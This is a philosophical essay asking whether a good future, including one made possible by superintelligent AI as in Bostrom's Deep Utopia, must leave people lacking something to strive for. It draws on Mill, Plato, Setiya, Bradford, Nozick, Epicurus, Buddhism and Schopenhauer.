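# Must a good future leave people something to strive for? The argument, and what it means for the aims of AI

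## The argument that a good future must lack something

People usually imagine an ideal society as one that lacks nothing important: nobody goes hungry, doctors can treat every illness, and the great injustices are over. Many also want its people to have something to strive for. According to the argument from striving, these two wishes conflict, because people strive for things they do not have. A future with something to strive for must therefore leave people lacking something. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and social reformer, had this worry in 1826, when he was 20, and the prospect of very capable AI has since revived it.

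### Mill's question

Mill writes in his *Autobiography* that he acquired an object in life, "to be a reformer of the world", when he first read the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the winter of 1821. He thought he had chosen well, because a reformer can always make some progress towards so large and distant an aim without ever exhausting it, and for several years this kept him happy. In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether it would bring him great joy if every change in institutions and opinions he was working for could happen at that very instant. His answer was "No!" He had expected to find all his happiness in pursuing a distant goal, and imagining it achieved removed the distance he had relied on. The end lost its charm, and he could see no reason to care about the means.

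Mill felt that the flaw in his life must be a flaw in life itself. He feared that if the reformers succeeded and everyone lived in freedom and physical comfort, the pleasures of life, "no longer kept up by struggle and privation, would cease to be pleasures". He even worried that new music would run out. The octave has only five tones and two semitones, which can be combined in only so many ways. He reasoned that composers must already have found most of the beautiful combinations, so there might be no room for a long line of future Mozarts.

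The episode is weak evidence about utopia, mostly for reasons Mill himself supplies. He was in "a dull state of nerves", in which things that normally please seem insipid, and he might have answered no to any question about joy. At the time, he attributed his condition to his schooling. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the general good, and his habit of analysis had then worn the attachment away. If he was right, the prospect of a reformed society only revealed a problem he already had. He also told the story long afterwards. The article *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* compares the final text with a draft of 1853–54 and notes that Mill cut words that gave emotional colour to his account of his father.

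Mill recovered. His gloom began to lift within about half a year, when a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel moved him to tears. In the autumn of 1828 he found in Wordsworth's poems a joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and would grow richer with every improvement in the human condition. So he came to think the fear was unfounded, at least for people who can learn to enjoy quiet contemplation. But he kept one part of it. He later thought that happy people are those who fix their minds on "some object other than their own happiness", such as the improvement of mankind or an art they follow for its own sake, and such people still seem to need that object to be unfinished.

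### The four premises

Mill's fear is easier to examine written out as an argument:

1. A good future gives people something worth striving for.
2. People strive only for what they lack.
3. To lack something worth having is a deficiency.
4. A good future contains no removable deficiency.

Striving here means sustained effort towards an end that a person has not yet secured and could miss, so training for a marathon counts but brushing one's teeth does not. An absence is the fact that something is not so, or not yet so, whether or not that makes anyone's life worse. A deficiency is an absence that makes a life worse than it ought to be, as hunger or an untreated illness does. Much of the argument depends on whether "lack" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3.

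Premise 1 relies on the idea of final value, the worth a thing has for its own sake rather than for what it leads to. Someone may accept the premise because she thinks striving has final value, or for the more modest reason that people with nothing to do become miserable.

Suppose a mathematician lives in a future that everyone calls good. By premise 1, she has something worth striving for, such as the proof of a conjecture she has worked on for years. By premise 2, she does not have the proof. A proof worth years of effort is presumably worth having, so by premise 3 her not having it is a deficiency in her life. The first three premises therefore imply that a good future must contain lives that lack something. But premise 4 rules out such a future if the deficiency is removable, and this one is, because she could not sensibly strive for a proof that nobody could find. So the future is not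 good. The argument does not depend on the example being mathematical, and anyone who accepts all four premises has to say that no future is good. Rejecting any one of them removes the contradiction.

The derivation has two steps that the premises don't state. The first goes from "worth striving for" to "worth having", which somebody could resist for ends whose worth lies mostly in the attempt. The second goes from "she can strive for it" to "someone could remove the lack". It isn't clear that Mill's old ideal of a goal nobody ever completely attains avoids this second step, since each bit of progress towards such a goal is attainable and is missing until somebody makes it.

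### A world that does not need human effort

In Mill's day, the conflict between ending social evils and having something to strive for could remain theoretical. Removing a great evil took generations of work, and that work gave reformers a purpose. A machine that could do the work at once would end the evil without giving them that purpose.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Menezes, 2016, *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*). Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people build superintelligent AI safely, use it well and arrive at what he calls a solved world. Life there would be post-instrumental, which means that "human efforts are not needed for any practical purpose". He compares people in this position to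 a greyhound that catches the mechanical lure and has never considered what to do with it. According to The Spectator's *what will we do when all our jobs are done for us*, he cites as a precedent Mill's worry that music might run out.

The post-instrumental condition goes well beyond the end of paid work. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy and thinks it a relatively superficial problem, because a culture of leisure could address it. People would still have hobbies, the arts, sport and conversation. In deep redundancy, leisure activities lose their practical point too. People exercise to get fit, but nanobots could condition their bodies while they slept. They study to gain knowledge, but an AI could edit it directly into their brains. In another review, Calum Chace extends the argument to shopping, gardening,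 collecting antiques and even parenting, if robots made better parents.

Bostrom is more hopeful about that last example than the summary suggests. In an interview with Johnathan Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, he named relationships as one of the more plausible remaining sources of purpose, since even a better robot parent would not continue the existing bond between parent and child. Chace doubts that people will ever reach a solved world, because every challenge they have met so far has revealed several new ones.

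Deep redundancy takes something away from people, but not quite what the four premises describe. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compared practical necessities, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. He described purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's different abilities, which is close to striving as defined above. Shortcuts threaten purpose because one could always ask the AI. People in a solved world would still lack some things they wanted. Two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world cannot both have it, however rich the world becomes. But they could not get any nearer to it by working, because machines would do nearly all the work better and more cheaply. A post-instrumental world can therefore contain plenty of absences and still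 offer little to strive for. The argument from striving ties striving to lacking, so it captures only part of Bostrom's worry.

### Two readings of the worry

"A good future must lack something" can mean two things. It may mean that the people living then must be missing something, as when the mathematician has no proof and perhaps some of her neighbours are still ill. Or it may mean that the future must be without something our lives contain, chiefly urgent causes, even if its people have all they need. The four premises set out the first worry. Mill voiced both within a few pages. His question to himself was about the second, the loss of a cause. His fear that pleasures need privation to last was about the first, since the citizens of the reformed society would have to go without something in order to enjoy anything.

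Whether people in the future must be missing something depends on whether any of their lives goes worse than it should. They may lack the urgent causes we have without that being a misfortune for any of them. Bostrom suggests that they could even gain something in return. He told Clearer Thinking that urgent needs are like the sun, which hides the stars by day. Once pain and injustice are gone, people might notice what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors, keeping up a tradition or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He offers this as a suspicion, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it now.

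The two worries are still connected. If something to strive for is itself worth having, then people who have removed every other lack now lack that, and by premise 3 this is a deficiency too. So a reply that shows how people could have everything they need may not answer the complaint that they would have no causes left.

### Why a capable AI would need an answer

A system that could remove every lack would need to know whether to do so. An AI that only follows instructions leaves that decision to whoever gives them. A value-aligned AI, one whose goals match what people value, has to start with an answer or work one out, which is difficult because people seem to value both having a proof and searching for it. Bostrom told Bi that people with very long lives might not want to solve every mystery straight away, since "ignorance might become a scarce commodity" worth saving. A system that answered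 every open question in its first week would leave them no mysteries to solve. Bostrom expects that some group, in an AI laboratory or a government or through a wider deliberation, will eventually have to decide what people want from the future, and he hopes they will not simply adopt the first idea that occurs to them. Hammerton agrees that this is a good reason to take up the subject, but complains that the book never returns to it, so that many readers may doubt whether deep redundancy deserves so much attention.

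### What each kind of answer gives up

Anyone who thinks a good future is possible has to reject at least one premise. Some reject premise 1 and say that a good life can do without striving. Mill leaned this way after reading Wordsworth. The economist John Maynard Keynes implied the same in a passage quoted in The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, where he wrote that people dread an age of leisure because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", which suggests that the demand for striving is a habit. How demanding premise 1 is depends on what "worth" means. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists increasingly strict versions. One person is content as long as life is more than artificial bliss, another wants a real possibility of failure, and a third wants to make a difference to the world that nobody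 has arranged for her benefit.

Those who reject premise 2 point to effort that doesn't aim to fill a gap, such as maintaining a friendship, where the person already has what she is working for. Those who reject premise 3 accept that the mathematician lacks her proof but deny that her life is worse for it. Defenders of games tend to reject premise 3, as do those who hope that people could find enough purpose in what Bostrom calls artificial purpose, meaning goals people set themselves in order to have something to pursue.

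Rejecting premise 4 means accepting that a good future may leave a real deficiency in place, even though someone could remove it, because removing it would sacrifice too much of something else. Alexander found the starkest version of this view in a few passing remarks by Bostrom about zones without utopia, where no machine is on hand to rescue a climber and a fall can kill. He admired the idea, then asked what should happen when a climber lying in a crevasse regrets her choice and calls for help.

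## Whether striving for something means lacking it

The argument from striving fails if "lack" means merely not having something in premise 2, about what people strive for, but means a misfortune in premise 3, about what counts as a deficiency.

### Socrates on desire

The classic argument for premise 2 comes from Plato's *Symposium*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925). At a party where the guests take turns praising Love, the poet Agathon calls Love beautiful. Socrates asks him whether someone who desires a thing has it at the time. Agathon says probably not, and Socrates gets him to agree that it is necessarily so, that whatever desires something must lack it and whatever lacks nothing desires nothing. Agathon has also said that Love desires beauty, so Love must lack beauty, and he admits that he did not know what he was talking about. Since good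 things are beautiful, Love must lack good things too.

Socrates himself raises the obvious counterexample that healthy people say they want to be healthy and rich people say they want to be rich. He answers that they already have these things, whether they wish it or not, so they must want to keep them in the future, and that their future health or wealth is "not yet provided or possessed".

This saves the rule only by stretching "lack" to cover things we would not normally say a person lacks. A healthy woman of forty does not lack the health she hopes to have at fifty. That health is absent only because she is not yet fifty, and her life today is no worse for that. If an absence this slight is enough for desire, premise 3 cannot be true of everything people desire.

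The rule is still open to dispute. A man sitting in the sun with his grandchildren seems to want what he already has, not merely another hour of it. But premise 2 doesn't need a rule about all desire, because it concerns only striving, and the man is making no effort. If "lack" means only absence, premise 2 follows almost directly from the definition of striving.

Socrates then reports what he learned from Diotima, a wise woman of Mantinea. Her first lesson bears on premise 3. Socrates had supposed that if Love is not beautiful, Love must be ugly. Diotima replies that Love is something in between, just as someone who has a correct opinion but can give no reason for it is neither knowledgeable nor ignorant. So someone who lacks a good need not be in the opposite, bad condition.

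But Diotima argues a little later that Love cannot be a god, because gods are happy, happy beings possess good and beautiful things, and Love lacks them. This is close to premise 3. Her argument works only if happiness requires having every good thing one desires. Someone who has many good things and is working towards one more would count as happy by a less strict standard, and Diotima gives no reason here for preferring the strict one.

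### Full jars and leaking jars

Lacking nothing might not be attractive anyway. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles tells Socrates that a person who lives rightly should let his desires grow as strong as possible and be able to satisfy them. Socrates infers that people are wrong to call those who want nothing happy. Callicles agrees, since otherwise "stones and corpses would be extremely happy".

Plato's Socrates first tries a fable in which thoughtless souls in Hades use a sieve to carry water to a leaky jar. The fable has no effect on Callicles, so Socrates describes two men who own jars for wine, honey, milk and other things that are scarce and hard to get. One man's jars are sound, so once he has filled them he can stop and be at ease. The other man's jars leak, and he must keep filling them night and day or suffer extreme distress.

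Callicles still prefers the leaking jars, because the man with full ones feels neither joy nor pain, and a pleasant life depends on having as much as possible flow in. Plato's Socrates replies that the holes must then be large too. He compares such a life to that of a plover, a bird that, according to Lamb's note, drinks water and then ejects it. He asks whether a man with an itch could live happily if he spent his whole life scratching. Callicles says that he would at least live pleasantly.

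The itch is a good objection because hardly anyone would choose to have an itch for the pleasure of scratching it. The pleasure of relieving a need therefore does not justify keeping the need. The same is true of hunger and thirst, which Callicles accepts as examples of what he means. Mill's fear that pleasures would fade without privation was a fear that all pleasures depend on a need, as scratching does.

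"Wanting nothing" can mean needing nothing or desiring nothing. Callicles has a point that the man with the full jars sounds inert, but the comparison with a stone only works for desiring nothing. A woman with enough food, good health and close friends may need nothing and still desire to learn the cello. The image of the jars doesn't cover her case, because the people in it only fill jars. Even the man with full jars could use his wine and honey, for example to give a dinner.

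### What is absent, and from whom

A violinist spends four months learning a sonata, and until near the end she cannot play the slow movement in tune. Her inability harms no one. Her neighbour, who has never held a violin, cannot play the sonata either, and nobody thinks his life is worse for it. Unlike him, she wants to play it, so if her inability is a deficiency, it must be because she has that desire.

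Arthur Schopenhauer thought wanting did have this effect, because he held that it is painful to want what one does not have. The philosopher Kieran Setiya (2014) answers in *The Midlife Crisis* with the example of a scientist working on an unsolved problem. She would prefer to have solved it, but that preference may be dispassionate, and she can enjoy each step towards the solution. The violinist may have some bad evenings. If practice makes her miserable, her misery is a deficiency, but other people learn the same sonata without being miserable.

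The same inability can be a deficiency in someone else's life. Suppose a stroke leaves a concert violinist unable to play a piece he has performed for thirty years. He may practise the same bars as the learner, but his effort is remedial because he is trying to recover something he has lost. So we can't tell from the goal alone whether not having reached it is a deficiency. We also have to ask what the person's life ought to contain, and people disagree about that.

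The standard can also change. Being unable to read was no misfortune in a village without writing, but it is a serious one where people have to read forms and road signs. I don't think every missing skill would come to seem like illiteracy if machines could teach anyone anything overnight. Illiteracy is bad because of what it shuts people out of, and the violinist is shut out only of playing one sonata.

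People also work to keep what they have. Someone who trains to stay fit lacks her future fitness only in the thin sense that Socrates needed, and this does her no harm today. Her effort has a point only if she could lose her fitness without it. Sometimes being vulnerable to such a loss is itself a misfortune. A man who must take a drug every day to keep his heart beating regularly would be better off if he didn't need it, so his effort is partly remedial even when he feels well.

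Friendship is different, because two friends are no worse off for needing to talk to stay close. Setiya adds that people usually act for the sake of a friend or the friendship itself, and treat the relationship as something to achieve only when it is fragile.

When someone acts for another person, whatever is missing is missing from the other person's life. A father teaching his five-year-old daughter to ride a bicycle can already ride one, and being unable to ride doesn't make her deprived. A composer who writes a quartet for friends gives them something they were managing without. Setiya argues that composing is valuable because listening to music is, yet it doesn't depend on any difficulty that people ought to wish away. Rescuing a drowning swimmer does depend on such a difficulty. So a person can have plenty to strive for while lacking nothing herself, and whether anyone is deprived depends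 on how badly off the person she is helping would be without her help.

Some activities have no end point. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes movements from actualities. Learning, building and losing weight are movements, because someone who is still learning something has not yet learnt it. Seeing, thinking and living well are actualities, because a person sees and has seen at the same time. Setiya draws a similar distinction between telic activities, which aim at a point where they will be finished, and atelic ones, which don't. Walking home is telic, but going for a walk and spending time with friends are atelic. People can stop an atelic activity but cannot complete it, and they already have what they want from it while they are doing it.

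The walker lacks nothing that her walk aims at, but she isn't striving either, because her end is secure as soon as she sets out. So she isn't a counterexample to premise 2. Those who think such activities are enough for a good life are rejecting premise 1 instead. Even they would find it hard to avoid lacking something. Setiya concedes that people cannot spend time with friends without doing something together, or do philosophy without reading a book or working through a problem, which are telic tasks. *Against Seizing the Day* (2021), a reply to Setiya, argues that strongly atelic activities are not enough for a meaningful life, which also needs lasting success in valuable projects directed at the future. If that is right, people living meaningful lives always have something they have not yet done.

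Setiya does find a defect in telic striving, other than pain. Someone who cares mainly about completing projects spends her days removing from her life the things that give it purpose, "as if you were to make friends for the sake of saying goodbye". If he is right, a violinist who only wants to finish sonatas has this defect in her life. As a remedy, he advises the scientist to seek the truth in order to be at work, and the same advice would have the violinist learn sonatas in order to be making music. She could follow it this evening and still be unable to play the slow movement, so her inability to play it was not the defect.

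Remedial striving fits premise 3 much better. When a doctor treats a patient for pneumonia, she may lack nothing herself, but the patient lacks health. The patient's life is plainly worse than it ought to be, and the treatment would have no point if it weren't. A doctor who hoped that people would keep falling ill so that she could keep curing them would have misunderstood the value of her work.

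Aristotle makes the same point about war in a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Setiya quotes. Nobody chooses war for its own sake, and a man who made enemies of his friends in order to have battles would seem "absolutely murderous". But a doctor does some things for their own sake. She may want to understand how lungs work, and she could go on studying them after the last case of pneumonia.

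| Kind of effort | Example | What is absent | From whom | Is the absence a deficiency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a new end | Learning a sonata | The ability to play it | The learner | No, unless her life ought already to include it |
| Keeping a good | Training to stay fit | The good's future | The person who has it now | No, unless needing the upkeep is itself a misfortune |
| Acting for someone else | Writing a quartet for friends | What the other person would gain | The other person | Only if the other person is badly off without it |
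| Activity with no end point | Going for a walk | Nothing the activity aims at | Nobody | No, and strictly this is not striving |
| Remedial striving | Treating pneumonia | Health | The patient | Yes |

### Desire in heaven

Everyone in these examples lives an ordinary life with some troubles. Christian theologians had reason to ask whether desire would continue in a life with God in which nothing is wrong.

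Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who died around 395, thought it would. His commentary on the life of Moses, part of which appears in English as *Moses and the Vision of God*, discusses a passage in Exodus where Moses asks to see God. The request puzzles Gregory because Moses seems to be asking for something he already had, since he had spoken with God as one speaks to a friend. Gregory concludes that each sight of God makes the soul want to see what it has not yet seen. He also thinks that spiritual activity, unlike any other, gains strength with use, so the soul becomes capable of more as it rises.

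There is no last stage, because God has no limits. Gregory argues that anything with a limit has something beyond it, as water surrounds fish and air surrounds birds, but nothing could surround God. Scholars call this endless progress epektasis, from the Greek for stretching forward. In Exodus, God tells Moses that he may not see God's face. Gregory reads this refusal as granting Moses's request, since truly seeing God means, in another translation of the *Life of Moses*, "never to be satisfied in the desire to see him".

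Gregory describes this desire as a kind of starvation, with Moses' soul still "famished and parched" after all the favours God had shown him. But a starving man gets worse with every hour he goes without food, whereas Moses keeps what he has received at each stage. Gregory compares a person of unstable character to someone climbing a sand dune, who takes long strides but slides back to the bottom. The man with the leaking jars is in much the same position. Moses stands on rock, and Gregory says that for him standing firm and moving forward are the same thing. His capacity to receive also grows as God fills him.

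Gregory even thinks it would be bad to stop striving. In *Life of Moses* he argues that a good thing is limited only by its opposite, as life is by death, so someone who stops advancing in virtue has begun to move towards evil. On this view the deficient person is the one who no longer seeks more, which reverses premise 3.

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, thought that perfect happiness brings desire to rest. He says in the *Summa Theologiae* that this happiness consists in seeing God's essence. In a passage quoted in *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God*, he argues that happiness "satisfies the appetite altogether, else it would not be the last end". So if people in heaven still desired something further, they would not yet be perfectly happy.

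This rest still involves love, as Aquinas explains in the part of the *Summa* headed *Of Those Things In Which Man's Happiness Consists*. People who acquire wealth find that it is not enough, come to despise it and look for something else. But the more perfectly people possess the highest good, the better they know it and the more they love it. Aquinas cites scripture: "They that eat me shall yet hunger." So the blessed, as he imagines them, differ from stones because they love what they have, though they don't strive for it, much as a person in Aristotle's example sees and has seen at the same time.

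Aquinas and Gregory disagree about whether a person's life is deficient if there is still more of God for her to see. Aquinas thinks that anything left to desire would show her happiness to be incomplete, which is premise 3 applied to the highest good. Gregory thinks that there is always more of an infinite good to see, so this cannot be a fault in her life. Nobody can settle this by observation, and Gregory's view depends on an infinite good and a soul that never stops growing, whereas a sonata is finite and a violinist gets tired. But his view does seem consistent, which is enough to show that a person can want more without her life being deficient.

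Someone can agree with Aquinas about heaven without accepting premise 3 for earthly lives. Aquinas's standard for heaven is perfect happiness, and a future could satisfy premise 4 while falling far short of that.

### Worse than it could be, or worse than it ought to be

A defender of premise 3 can object that the violinist's life would be better if she could play the sonata, since otherwise she would have no reason to learn it. Her life is therefore worse than it could be, and one might call that a deficiency. But then everyone has a deficiency for each language they don't speak and each worthwhile book they haven't read, and nobody with limited time could be free of them. Premise 4 would then require a good future to give each person every good thing within reach, which is more than people are asking for when they hope for an end to hunger and disease.

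Premise 4 is convincing if "deficiency" means something that makes a life worse than it ought to be. But in that sense premise 3 is false of both the violinist and the mathematician. The mathematician's life can be going as well as it should while she is still looking for her proof. I can't find a meaning of "deficiency" that makes premises 3 and 4 both plausible for every kind of striving.

Both are plausible for remedial striving, such as curing, rescuing and reforming, which requires someone to be badly off. The argument therefore still has force against anyone who thinks nothing else is worth striving for. Setiya's reading of Mill's breakdown suggests that Mill was in this position at 20. Until then, his life had given him no idea of what was worth doing besides reducing other people's suffering.

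## Whether striving is good in itself

If effort matters only for what it brings, people who already had everything could give it up and lose nothing, unless they couldn't cope without it. Premise 1 would then be hard to defend. Psychologists can study whether people cope without effort, but whether effort is good in itself is a much older question, and philosophers still disagree about it.

### Difficulty as a good

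The philosopher Gwen Bradford has made the most thorough case for final value. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product, which may be a cure, a novel, or just standing on a summit. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. Flukes don't count as achievements because the process must be competent. In *Failure*, Bradford gives the example of a man who has never played golf and swings while facing the wrong way, but gets a hole-in-one because a bird catches his ball and drops it in the hole.

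Bradford objects to the view, which many people would hold, that an achievement is worth exactly what its product is worth. She calls this the Simple Product view. She argues that being on top of Everest has no value in itself, and that a helicopter could put someone there without any achievement. Her opponent might answer that the climb itself is the valuable product. But *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains that the opponent then has to say why climbing is valuable, and Bradford thinks the most plausible answer is that it is difficult.

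Bradford also compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, in an example that Hirji (2018) retells in *Not Always Worth the Effort*. Their novels are equally good. Smith has the usual frustrations, but Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog while he is writing, struggles with his mental health and finds the work agonising. Bradford judges Jones's achievement to be better. Since the novels are equally good, she concludes that the difficulty must account for the difference.

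Bradford explains how difficulty could be good by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a human life goes well when a person exercises characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists usually count reason among these capacities, and she adds the will. Doing something difficult takes effort, which is an exercise of the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. She thinks that exercising both in a single process with a single outcome is worth more than exercising each separately.

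This explanation is less secure than the examples. Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, admits that the theory has few defenders and many critics. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that some readers might agree that the will is worth developing because they are thinking of Kant's good will, which chooses what morality requires. But Bradford means the capacity for effort, and a burglar may have a great deal of that. She accepts that a clever art theft is an achievement and has some value as one, though the harm it does may far outweigh that value.

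The example of the novelists can also be challenged. Readers may admire Jones for persevering without thinking that his life went better for it. An example Hirji adapts from Virginia Woolf strengthens the challenge. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William gets schooling and the freedom to explore the theatre, and he writes masterpieces. Judith gets housework, ridicule and a forced marriage, and she writes middling sonnets in her spare minutes. If more difficulty makes for a better achievement, Judith's is worth more than William's, and more than the great poems she would have written in kinder circumstances. Bradford could rightly reply that Judith's determination is deeply impressive. Hirji answers that the obstacles made a psychological achievement possible but got in the way of an artistic one.

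She distinguishes difficulty that is part of an activity from difficulty that merely gets in its way. Finding the right word is part of writing a sonnet, while a husband's hostility only makes it harder to get the writing done. So a future that freed Judith from housework and ridicule would take nothing from her as a poet, and her poems would still be hard to write.

Hirji also doubts that an achievement has to be difficult. A virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice with ease seems to achieve more than an amateur who struggles through it, and may take pride in that ease. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, thinks that people who admire effortless success are judging ability rather than achievement. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, still measures achievement by difficulty, but defines difficulty by how much effort the task would take other people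 engaged in the same activity. The virtuoso's performance then counts as difficult even though he barely exerts himself. Dunkle compares him only with actual people, living or dead, so a machine that could also play the caprice would not make the performance less valuable.

### Counting sand

Suppose a woman spends forty years counting the grains of sand on a beach. She works hard and knows what she is doing, but hardly anyone would say that it makes her life better. So an achievement seems to need more than difficulty to make a life better.

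Bradford can answer that counting is mostly tedious. She treats only effort above a certain intensity as difficulty, so that a very long undemanding task does not outrank a short hard one. Similarly, the philosopher Douglas Portmore, whom von Kriegstein quotes, says that doing a set of simple sums on paper takes more effort than using a calculator but is tedious rather than difficult. The problem remains, though, because the woman could make her task harder by counting in a gale while keeping several tallies in her head. Dunkle's version of the problem is a scholar who injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before writing an essay.

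Bradford accepts the result and tries to make it seem less strange. Washing all one's clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, she says, and people do bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. Her reason for not taking up the washboard is that there are more valuable things to do. This is a good reply today, because making cancer research needlessly hard would delay a cure. It is weaker in a future where nobody is waiting for one. Bradford could still tell the woman on the beach that she would do better to learn the cello. But if the counting is just as hard as the cello, the cello must be better for some reason other than difficulty.

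In her revised account, Hirji proposes that an achievement tests the limit of some valuable human capacity, of which the will is only one. Learning the cello develops a person's musical ability, while counting sand develops little besides patience. So the sand-counting example gives a reason to doubt that difficulty alone makes a task worth doing, but it doesn't show that difficulty adds nothing to a task that is already worth doing.

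In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore argues instead that what a person has invested in a goal depends on how much she has sacrificed for it, and that this affects how much reaching it adds to her welfare. If so, achievements might add less to people's lives in a very rich future, where people would have little to give up except their time.

### The price of being able to fail

In her 2015 book, Bradford held that a failed attempt can still be an achievement if it was difficult and competent. On that view, the mathematician who never finds her proof would still have had much of what was worth having. Bradford has since qualified this in *Failure*, where she holds that reaching the goal adds value of its own and that some failures are bad in themselves, not only because success is lost.

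Bradford uses a marathon to explain the difference between failing and merely not succeeding. To fail, in her view, is to get the outcome one was trying to avoid. Frida, an elite runner, aims to place rather than finish lower down, so she fails if she comes 564th. Georgia aims to be at least as fast as last year rather than slower, so she succeeds if she comes 564th but beats her old time by a minute. If a tornado stops the race just after the start, nobody succeeds, but nobody fails either.

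If she is right, premise 1 has a bad consequence that the four premises leave out. People who can really fail sometimes will, and their failures will be bad for them. Only by luck, then, could a planner get a future that has striving and nothing bad in it. But a planner could accept Frida's 564th place if the aim were only to keep people's lives from going worse than they ought to.

### What the experience machine leaves out

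Robert Nozick gives a different argument for the value of doing things. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give people any experience they liked. A woman could feel that she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her head. She would choose her experiences beforehand and, once inside, would believe they were real. Nozick adds that everyone else could plug in too, so she would not have to stay out to look after them.

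Nozick expects people to refuse a machine that would give them any experience they wanted while their bodies floated in a tank. If they cared only about how their lives felt from the inside, they would have no reason to refuse, so he infers that other things matter to them. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that human beings did not make. Bradford uses the case against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad. A hedonist can count the pleasure of having finished something hard, but she can't count a real achievement as better in itself than a perfect imitation.

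The argument depends on why people refuse the machine. They might distrust it, or they might be attached to the lives they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. Many said they would stay. Attachment to a familiar life may therefore explain some of the refusals, but probably not all of them, since a novelist who discovered that she had never written a word would surely feel a loss.

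Even if Nozick is right that people want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, doing things is broader than striving. A woman who goes for a walk with a real friend is doing something without striving for anything, and the experience machine would deprive her of that too. Nozick's example does more to defend a post-instrumental world than to attack it, because people there could still climb real mountains and fail to reach the top, although nobody would need them to climb.

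As Dunkle reports it, Bradford imagines a utopia where people can have whatever they need at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill. She expects they would still look for challenges. Since they wouldn't need them to get anything or to avoid being bored, she concludes that difficult processes must be worth choosing for their own sake, as Thomas Hurka has also argued about games. Her conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people brought up to strive might keep looking for challenges out of habit, as Keynes thought they would. It is only a guess that their great-grandchildren would look for challenges too.

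### Contentment

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, would not have missed the challenges. In his *Letter to Menoeceus* he says that pleasure is the goal of life, by which he means freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance. He divides desires into natural and necessary ones, such as hunger; natural but unnecessary ones, such as the desire for expensive food; and empty ones, such as the desire for fame. He thinks necessary desires are easy to satisfy, but empty ones have no limit, so people who pursue them are never at peace.

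Epicurus's case against needless effort relies partly on a claim in his *Principal Doctrines* that once the pain of want has gone, bodily pleasure can vary but cannot increase. If he is right, someone who is free from pain and fear already has as much pleasure as she can have. Further effort could bring her a different pleasure but no greater one, so it makes sense only when it protects her from trouble later. A violinist who is already at ease, for example, wouldn't improve her life by learning another sonata.

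The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, replied that a life without pain is the condition of someone asleep. That is unfair to how Epicurus lived, since he spent his days talking philosophy with friends in a garden. According to a surviving saying attributed to him, enjoyment in philosophy comes with the learning rather than after it. But it is hard to believe his claim that pleasure can't increase once pain is gone. People who go to a wonderful concert on an already painless evening tend to think the concert made it better, not just different.

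The first of the Buddha's four noble truths is that life as people ordinarily live it involves *dukkha*, usually translated as suffering or unsatisfactoriness. The second is that this suffering comes from craving, which the texts divide into craving for sense pleasures, for existence and for non-existence. A person who craves something suffers while she lacks it, and once she has it she clings to a thing that will not last. The third truth is that suffering ends when craving ends, and the fourth is that there is a path to ending it.

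Striving has a place in Buddhism, since the path to awakening includes right effort, but only as a means. In one discourse, a brahmin named Unnabha objects that nobody could get rid of desire by using desire. The disciple Ananda asks whether he had wanted to come to the park where they are talking, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Unnabha agrees that it did. The desire for awakening is meant to subside the same way once awakening is reached.

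This doesn't commit Buddhists to inactivity. They distinguish craving from a wholesome wish to act, and the Buddha is supposed to have taught for about forty-five years after he had nothing left to attain. A violinist might practise with such a wish, caring about the music without minding much whether she ever masters it. Her striving would then do her no harm. But a defender of premise 1 needs the claim that her life must contain striving, and a Buddhist would still deny that.

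A modern hedonist can reject Epicurus's ceiling on pleasure and treat effort like any other experience, as good when people enjoy it and bad when they don't. On this view, a machine that removes unpleasant effort makes people better off. But a hedonist may still hope for a future full of absorbing work, because people can enjoy working hard. Von Kriegstein mentions flow states, in which someone is so absorbed that she works very hard without having to force herself. If a drug could produce the same feelings with no work, though, the hedonist has to say that nothing would be missing. Anyone who thinks something would be missing has a reason to accept Nozick's conclusion, while anyone who agrees with the hedonist has little reason to accept premise 1.

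### Pain, boredom and resistance

Schopenhauer agreed with the Buddhists that wanting is painful, but he doubted that ordinary people could find peace by getting what they want. In sections 56 to 58 of *The World as Will and Representation*, he describes every living thing as striving without a final goal. He defines suffering as the will being blocked from its current goal, and satisfaction as the will reaching it. A new striving soon follows, or boredom does if there is nothing new to want, so he compares life to a pendulum swinging between pain and boredom. He thinks this is why people who had put all their torments into hell had only boredom left for heaven. He sees the same pattern in the ordinary week, with six days of want and a Sunday of boredom.

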